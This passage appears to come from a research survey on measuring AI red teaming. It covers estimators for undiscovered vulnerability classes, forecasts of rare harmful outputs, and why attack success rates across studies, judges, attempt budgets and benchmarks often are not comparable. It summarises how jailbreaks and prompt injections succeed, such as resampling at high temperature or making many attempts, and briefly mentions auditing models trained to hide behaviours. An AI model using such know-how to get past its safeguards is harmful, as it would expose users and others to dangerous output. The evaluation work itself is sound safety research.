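If planted flaws are mostly easier than natural ones, low recall is more informative than high recall. A benchmark that misses six of ten easy flaws probably misses harder ones too, but it could find all ten and still miss many natural ones. Planted flaws may also be different from natural ones rather than easier, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating failure on their trojans as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

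For a direct test, researchers could collect models with known natural weaknesses, plant similar weaknesses in other copies, and run several equally large benchmarks on all of them. If the benchmarks that found more planted flaws also found more natural ones, developers could reasonably use planted flaws to choose between benchmarks.

The researchers would need to repeat this with several ways of planting flaws, because the method made a big difference to the results in AuditBench. The agent's best tool raised its success rate to 86.6% on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

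## How much is still undiscovered when testing stops?

Planting flaws gives testers a known total, but it takes a lot of work. Testers can also estimate how much they have missed from the failures they have already found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a way to do this from ecologists, who survey a rainforest by catching some of its animals and sorting them into species, knowing that they have missed many of the rarer ones. In one survey Böhme cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods, from 6,144 species, in half a hectare of forest.

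Böhme treats each test input as an animal and each distinct program behaviour as a species. In red teaming, each successful attack would be a sighting and each vulnerability class a species. His main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample carry almost all the information about the missing ones. If testing has found many classes only once, it has probably missed others that are about as rare.

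### The chance that the next success is new

Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful attacks into 40 classes, 12 of which have turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will belong to a new class is:

U = f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%

Here f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one success, and n is the number of successes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes.

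We can see why the formula works by removing one of the 200 successes at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be new to the team only if it were the only member of its class, which is true of 12 of the 200. Strictly, this gives the chance of a new class after 199 successes, which is almost the same as the chance after 200.

The estimate is rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of successes. With 200 successes, the typical error could be as large as 5.6 percentage points, almost as big as the estimate. With 2,000, it would be at most 1.8 points. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas and cut the mean squared error by about a fifth, which makes the typical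 error only about a tenth smaller.

The 6% is the chance per success, not per attempt. If the 200 successes took 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new class is 12/4,000, or 0.3%. The team can expect to make about 330 more attempts before finding one.

### A lower bound on the number of classes

The Chao1 estimator also uses f₂, the number of classes with exactly two successes. If S is the number of classes found so far, it gives a lower bound on the total:

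total ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

If six classes have turned up twice, the bound is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52. The team has then found at most about 77% of the classes. (The full formula multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference here.)

The bound comes from comparing how many rare classes turn up zero, one and two times. Suppose class i turns up λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size. If it is rare, its chances of turning up zero, one and two times are about e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Adding up each chance over all the classes gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, where f₀ is the number of missing classes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal when all the classes are equally likely. If some are much rarer than others, the true total is higher than the bound.

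The inequality holds for expected values, so an unlucky sample can still give an estimate that is too high. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If three classes, rather than six, had been seen twice, it would be 64, and with twelve it would be 46.

The same counts can help a team decide whether to continue. Böhme gives a formula for the number of new classes that m more successes should reveal:

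new classes = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m]

If 12 classes are still undiscovered, another 200 successful attacks should reveal seven or eight of them. The chance that the next success belongs to a new class would then be about 2%. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample size.

### How well the estimates work for software

Böhme added these estimates to AFL, the fuzzer that Klees and colleagues also studied, and counted each path through a program as a species. In one run on a library that reads images, AFL reported the following:

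| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, AFL had found 5,392. The estimate was supposed to be a lower bound, but it was probably too high at first and then too low, although never far off.

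Böhme then ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. The estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four of the programs, and within 48 hours for the other two. But the final value was itself an estimate, made at 100 hours, so this partly shows that the estimates stabilized rather than that they were accurate. For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the figures at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths, but the runs found an average of 10,846 when Böhme let them continue to 800 hours.

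Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that a lack of test programs with known totals has limited checks on such estimates. Red-teaming researchers could make a test case by planting many flaws in one model, then comparing the estimated number with the number they planted.

### Attackers that learn

All these formulas assume that each sighting is an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't change. AFL violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. In the run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, then rose sharply. This can happen when a fuzzer finds an exact value that a program requires before running most of its code. A red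 team that discovers a new trick could see a similar jump.

Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades in fuzzing because the fuzzer AFL eventually spends hours cycling through the same stored inputs without finding anything new. This is less reassuring for red teaming, where people keep inventing techniques. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also treats adaptive bias as a central difficulty in predicting how quickly a fuzzer will keep reaching new code.

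An attacker can also learn to repeat itself, as the reinforcement-learning attacker CtH did. Such an attacker produces few classes that appear only once, so its Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero. That estimate might be accurate for this attacker, but another attacker could still find many new classes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

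No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing or Chao estimates to red teaming of language models. In the closest work, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much evidence a given number of tests provides. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. An independent repeat would have to start over with a different person or random seed and no information from the first trial.

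A newer estimator, from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), could work with trials of this kind. They noticed that Good-Turing can fail badly when one test reveals many new things at once. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of unexplored code, and the number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

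On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Its error was also up to ten times smaller than Good-Turing's when the fuzzer adapted as it went.

A red team could apply this method to whole campaigns. If 5 of 20 independent campaigns each found at least one class that no other campaign found, the chance that another campaign would find a new class is about 5/20, or 25%. Attackers can adapt within a campaign, as long as they start each one afresh. Twenty campaigns would give only a rough estimate.

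### Capture-recapture with two red teams

Ecologists also estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Leverett and colleagues describe a version for software, in which one team looks for vulnerabilities, nobody fixes them, and a second team searches the same code. The estimate, known as the Lincoln index, is:

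N = (n_A × n_B)/m

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of classes that teams A and B find, and m is the number that both find. Suppose team A finds 40 classes and team B finds 26, including 20 of team A's. Team B has found half of team A's classes, so it has probably found about half of all classes. The estimated total is n_A × n_B/m = 40 × 26/20 = 52. Together the teams have found 46, which leaves about six undiscovered.

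This works only if team B is no more or less likely to find a class that team A found than one that team A missed. Red teams often read the same papers and use the same tools, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If 24 of team B's 26 classes were also on team A's list, the estimate would fall to 43. There may also be classes that neither team's methods can find. If there were 30 of these in the original example, the true total would be 82, but the formula would still give 52.

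The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work between them, they will find few of the same classes even if together they have found nearly everything. The same happens if they give one weakness different names. A developer using this method should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, keep each team's findings from the other, and have one person label both sets of results.

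### Is there a fixed total?

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) doubts that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in any practical sense. Spring bases part of the argument on a computer science theorem that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Spring also notes that a vulnerability is a violation of a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time.

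This is a good reason not to read 52 as the number of vulnerabilities a model has. It is less of a problem for the Good-Turing estimate, which measures the chance that the next success is new. That chance is defined even if the number of vulnerabilities is infinite.

That chance still depends on how finely the researcher divides the classes. The estimate is 100% if each of the 200 successes counts as its own class, and zero if they all fall into a few broad classes with many successes each.

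Recent work on other machine-learning systems shows the same effect. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate how much of a system's real-world use falls in situations with too few examples in its data:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over situations x with fewer than τ examples

P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use. With τ = 1, Good-Turing estimates the blind-spot mass. One dataset came from body-worn motion sensors. Dividing its 14 activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 situations and raised the blind-spot mass, even though the data were the same.

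Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 both for wrist-sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions, and conclude that the problem is general. The similar figures support that conclusion less than they seem to, because the admissions were sorted by such detailed diagnoses that most were bound to have fewer than five cases, and the sensor data was divided especially finely for this comparison. They also describe using each situation's share of the sample as P(x), which gives no weight to situations that never appeared. A red team could still report how many of its successes belong to classes seen fewer than five times, since its conclusions about those classes are the least reliable.

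### Rare does not mean harmless

A 6% chance of finding a new class doesn't measure how much damage that class could do. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each situation's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their example, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2.

If successes in known classes cause an average of 1 unit of harm and those in undiscovered classes cause 50, the undiscovered 6% would account for 76% of the expected harm. Nobody knows how harmful an undiscovered class is, so the weight has to be a guess. When Wei and colleagues evaluate their automated red-teaming system, they report severity separately from the rate at which it finds new vulnerabilities. This at least keeps a long list of minor findings from looking serious.

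### Forecasting rare behaviour

Good-Turing doesn't help when no attack has succeeded, because f₁ and the estimate are then both zero. But a clean result still limits how common failures can be. Kaur calculates that if a model passes 520 independent tests, its failure rate on tests of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A rate near that limit would still mean many failures for a model that answers millions of requests. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass all 520 tests 95% of the time.

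In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from tests that the model passes. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. The researchers measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a small set, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

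Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the most dangerous prompts, this relationship is a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b, where ψₙ = −log(−log pₙ)

They fit a and b to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line. For example, suppose −ln pₙ is 20 for the worst prompt in 100 and 10 for the worst in 1,000. It halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is 5 for the worst in 10,000 and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000. The four corresponding probabilities are about 2 in a billion, 1 in 22,000, 0.7% and 8%.

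Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

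Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

Small probabilities also add up across many users. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer.

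The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The researcher also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur but can't reveal unknown kinds.

Red teams can also use such forecasts to decide how to use their compute. Jones and colleagues forecast whether an attacker model that uses little compute per prompt, and so writes many prompts, would find a more dangerous prompt than a model that uses more compute and writes fewer. Their forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. When the two models' best prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

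## When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't show which model is safer or which attack is stronger, because the two rates measure different things or measure them badly. They give two conditions that together make a comparison valid.

### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

An ASR is an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to estimate is called the estimand. To say what the estimand is, a researcher needs a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues divide into three parts:

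| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | What stands in for it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, s | Which responses count as undesirable | The judge |
| Goal distribution, D | Which harmful requests matter, and how much weight each gets | The benchmark's list of goals |
| Conditions, C | What the attacker knows, can change and can spend | The attack's settings |

For an attacker who gets one response per request, the estimand is the attack success probability:

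α = P(s(L(x), x) = 1), for a request x drawn from D

where L(x) is the model's response under the conditions C, and s returns 1 if that response is undesirable.

The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its estimand.

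A precise estimand can still be useless. If an attack counted as successful whenever the response contained the word "hibiscus", researchers could measure α perfectly without learning anything about safety.

Two attack success rates can be comparable even if the tests used different procedures. To compare how often a model produces toxic speech in English and in French, a researcher needs the same definition of toxic speech for both languages but different prompts, and perhaps different judges.

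*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) argued that ASRs generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows comparisons that meet the two conditions.

The two conditions matter when someone compares attack success rates, but not when red teaming only looks for examples of failure. One genuine harmful response proves that the model can produce it, whatever the judge's error rate or the number of attempts.

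### One response against 392

In the main example, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on the chat model Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for a leading rival.

Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They sampled eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. They then used a scoring model to select the most promising response for the judge to mark. The rival attack searches for a string of text to add to the request, and it got a single response after 500 steps.

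When Chouldechova and colleagues tested this procedure, they found that using a scoring model lowered the ASR only modestly compared with letting the judge see every response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

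1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would score close to 100% under this rule. A fairer comparison would also give the rival attack 392 attempts, for example by testing 392 of the strings it produced during its search.

Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request at each setting. With one response per request, the ASR on Llama 2 13B stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings, but with 49 it rose at higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random.

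An extreme example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If instead every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the ASR is 20% with one attempt but over 99.9% with 49. The average chance of success per attempt is the same, but an attacker who can keep trying benefits when more requests have some chance of success.

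Resending the unmodified request should therefore be the baseline for any attack that gets many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an ASR of 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate.

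The 0.83 probably overstates how often the model gave real help. The judge was Huang and colleagues' classifier, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also used in a similar experiment. In that experiment, Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. The classifier marked 80% of the requests as successes, but an informal manual review found about 42%. Asking repeatedly still made a real difference, because the ASR with a single response per request had been zero.

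### Attempt budgets

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewords requests beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 64% to 32% when the first could collect up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both could submit at most five, the fictional-scenario attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

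*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

A developer can't work out the ASR for many attempts from the ASR for one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a prompt injection benchmark at three budgets. The last column shows what the ASR would have been if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success:

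| Attempts | Measured ASR | ASR if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some goals were much harder to achieve than others. Feng and colleagues model this variation by assuming that each request has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives:

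ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a is smaller when more requests have a near-zero chance of success. If the ASR after 100 attempts is 60% and a is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

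*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing attempt budgets before the test and reporting the ASR at each one, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering budget afterwards. NIST also advises testing attacks over several attempts, since this may give more realistic results.

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring each attack's success rate over repeated trials. The researchers generated 384 attacks and ran each 50 times against the same target. Many almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. The average of these rates estimates the usual single-attempt ASR, but the individual rates also show whether an attacker has a few dependable attacks or many that rarely work.

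If researchers published these rates, readers could estimate the ASR for other numbers of attempts. But 50 trials are too few to reliably find the rarest successes. An attack that works 1% of the time would fail all 50 trials 61% of the time, yet would almost certainly work at least once in 392 attempts. GPT-4o was also the attacker, target and judge, with random sampling in each role, so some of the variation may come from inconsistent judging.

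*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter rule for combining attempts, counting a request as successfully attacked only if every attempt works. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding every time. The strict rule measures how dependable an attack is, but a developer who worries about a single leak of dangerous information needs the lenient rule, which counts a request as successfully attacked if any attempt works.

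Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used "Top-1" ASR for two different measures. One is the share of goals achieved by the best single attack template, and the other is the share achieved by at least one template. If three templates achieve four, three and two of a benchmark's ten goals, with no overlap, the first measure is 40% and the second is 90%.

Other conditions can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

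Attack success rates can also have different denominators. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), about a ninth of its single-attempt rate in the benchmark figures reported by The Decoder. The competition counted every chat, including those in which people were trying out ideas, whereas the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, so neither figure is the model's "true" ASR.

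### Judge error

Two ASRs with the same estimand can still differ because of the judge. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes.

With one response per goal, a share α of the responses are real successes, and the judge correctly marks TPR × α of the total. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge wrongly marks FPR × (1 − α) of the total. Adding these together gives the expected ASR:

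E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, called E and F here. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
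| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model F looks less safe only because the judge wrongly flags more of the failed attacks on it as successful and misses fewer of the successful ones. A larger benchmark wouldn't help, since the measured ASRs would just get closer to 0.46 and 0.60.

This can happen in practice because models fail and refuse in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a model judge.

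If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. It estimates the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample and reports a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction requires a judge that does better than guessing.

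Estimating the error rates once and using them for every model reduces expensive labelling, but it can widen a false gap between models. In the example, the average TPR is 0.83 and the average FPR is 0.23. Using these for both models gives estimates of 0.38 for E and 0.62 for F, which increases the false gap from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can reverse a comparison. In one test on exam questions, the corrected estimate confidently favoured the less accurate model. The error grows as TPR − FPR shrinks, because the correction divides by that difference. Fiedler therefore recommends checking that TPR − FPR, calculated separately for each model, is similar across models, but warns that this isn't enough to justify sharing error rates. The check would miss the problem with models E and F, because TPR − FPR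 is 0.60 for both.

The choice of judge can also change how attacks rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three models, including one that translates requests into less widely used languages. That attack ranked first, with an ASR of 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The absence of a refusal phrase was therefore a poor measure of harmful help, even though the keyword check had applied its rule correctly.

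False successes also build up over repeated attempts, as they do with technique coverage. If each failed attempt has an independent 1% chance of being scored as a success, an attack that never works would have an ASR of 39.5% with 50 attempts per goal. Comparing that ASR with one from a single attempt per goal would violate both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for such errors in responses to HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. Sometimes they almost all agreed on the wrong label, so adding more judges may not help.

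These figures show that a flagged response is weak evidence of a successful attack. They don't show how accurate the judges are on ordinary test results, because the researchers left out every response that the first judge had passed as safe. Those would have included most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

The researchers also multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many attempts went from the highest ASR to the lowest. This correction may lower the ASR too much when an attack produces several flagged responses for one goal, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

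### The judge's instructions

Using the same model as judge in two studies doesn't make their ASRs comparable if the judge's instructions differ. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response 12 times, with different instructions each time.

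The instructions differed in two planned ways. Half told the judge to assess each claim in the response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half described the judge as an expert, and half used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. These were the lowest and highest shares of responses judged harmful:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
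|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from wording changes that were supposed to make no difference. DeepSeek V3's attack success rate rose by 20.1 points between two versions of the same combination, while it varied by 24.2 points across all 12 sets of instructions.

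The rankings changed less than the rates. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model every time. But the order of models with similar rates was unreliable. GLM-5 had a rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8% under one set of instructions, but 15.0% and 16.8% under another.

Copyright requests account for much of the effect. The share of copyright responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Since copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. HarmBench's procedure checks copyrighted text with a matching program, so researchers who follow it should avoid much of this variation.

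Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate, so the experiment shows that the verdicts disagree but not how large any error is. Researchers can still make their results easier to compare by publishing the judge's exact instructions and reporting the range of ASRs across several wordings.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates aren't comparable if the requests don't represent the harm being measured. In their audit of the earlier study's 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Only one would clearly break the policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline, and two clearly wouldn't break it.

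Many of the ten prompts were questions about whether the model could do something rather than instructions to do it. One was about whether it could help produce a large number of social media posts for a political campaign. Llama 3 asked for more details and didn't write any posts. It refused the only request that was clearly a violation. The earlier study had nevertheless reported ASRs of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as evidence that jailbreaks could bypass OpenAI's ban on political activities.

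Harmless requests can also distort comparisons between models. If a fifth of a benchmark's requests are harmless, a model that answers only those has an ASR of 20%. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, although it is no safer and much less useful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, therefore recommends including requests that are known to be harmless and counting refusals of them as errors.

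Comparing a model's ASRs for different kinds of harm is harder still, even if every request is valid. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests for one category may be like a beginner's test and those for another like a graduate exam.

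## How can benchmarks with different items be compared?

Even with the same judge and the same number of attempts, two benchmarks can give a model different ASRs because they contain different items. In the earlier example, model A fails 10%, 80% and 100% of the items that use techniques P, Q and R, and model B fails 40%, 0% and 0%. With other proportions of these items, the same two models would get very different ASRs:

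| Shares of P, Q and R items | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% (the original) | 25% | 32% |
| One third each | 63% | 13% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 74% | 8% |

A looks safer than B on the first benchmark and far less safe on the other two. None of the three mixes is right by default. The original mix reflects how easy P items were to produce, while equal shares treat the three techniques as equally important.

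### How much real benchmarks differ

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of five open safety benchmarks. They turned the prompts into vectors, compressed the vectors to two dimensions and grouped similar prompts into six clusters, with themes such as hate, weapons and criminal planning. The benchmarks concentrated on different clusters. GretelAI's prompts leaned towards privacy, for example, and WildGuardMix's towards self-harm. Prompt length also differed, with medians of 55 to 136 characters in three benchmarks and over 700 in the other two.

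The clusters are only moderately distinct, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, and one of the two methods for choosing the number of clusters suggested five. The clusters also describe only what the prompts request, not which attack techniques the prompts use.

Changing the mix of items in a benchmark doesn't always change how models rank. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) randomly reweighted the items in several ordinary language benchmarks 100,000 times. On three of them, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, one of those three, about half of the weightings reversed the order of the top two models. On a set of news summaries, scores changed by at most 3% and the order of the models almost never changed.

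In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small open models on five safety suites and concluded that rankings are not directly comparable across suites. Spearman's ρ is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the average scores the paper publishes for three of the suites, it is about 0.72 between AirBench and HarmBench, 0.57 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.32 between AirBench and SALAD-Bench. One model, OLMo 2 1B, came fourth on AirBench and 24th on SALAD-Bench.

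Different items explain only part of this disagreement. SALAD-Bench also used a different judge. In addition, small models often wrote text that the judges could call neither harmful nor safe, and these unclear answers earned half a point. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with no safety training, came fifth on AirBench because 69% of its answers were unclear and few of the rest were harmful. When Shaik and colleagues tried several other ways of scoring the unclear answers on HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places out of 16. Larger models give far fewer unclear answers, so their rankings may agree better.

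### Reweighting to a common mix

The cheapest remedy is to calculate the ASR for each class of items separately, then combine the classes using weights that are the same for every benchmark:

reweighted ASR = Σ wₖ × ASRₖ

Here ASRₖ is the ASR on class k, and wₖ is the weight the researchers have agreed to give that class. The weights add up to 1. Researchers can do this without new tests if the benchmarks' builders publish results by class.

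Reweighting assumes that items in the same class are equally hard to resist in both benchmarks. If one benchmark's P items are polished and the other's are clumsy, giving P the same weight in both won't make the benchmarks comparable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes measuring how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn a benchmark's distribution of difficulty into the one the researcher wants. A large mismatch can distort the gap between two models and sometimes reverse their order.

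Reweighting also can't supply results for a class that a benchmark lacks. Suppose a second benchmark has P and Q items but no R items. With equal weights for the three classes, model A's ASR could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, depending on how it would have done on R. The researcher could drop R from both benchmarks, which would give A 45% and B 20%. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out R, the class where A is weakest.

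Giving a small class a lot of weight also makes the estimate less precise. In the original benchmark, equal weighting makes the five R items count for a third of the result. If results vary equally within each class, the 100 items then give an estimate about as precise as 32 items split evenly among the classes would.

### Shared items and shared models

Examiners who write a new version of a test can repeat some of the old questions. These questions, called anchor items, show whether a change in scores comes from the test-takers or from the test. The same method works for attacks. Suppose two benchmarks share 20 anchor items, and each benchmark has tested a different model:

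| | ASR on the benchmark's other items | ASR on the anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| Model G, first benchmark | 30% | 20% |
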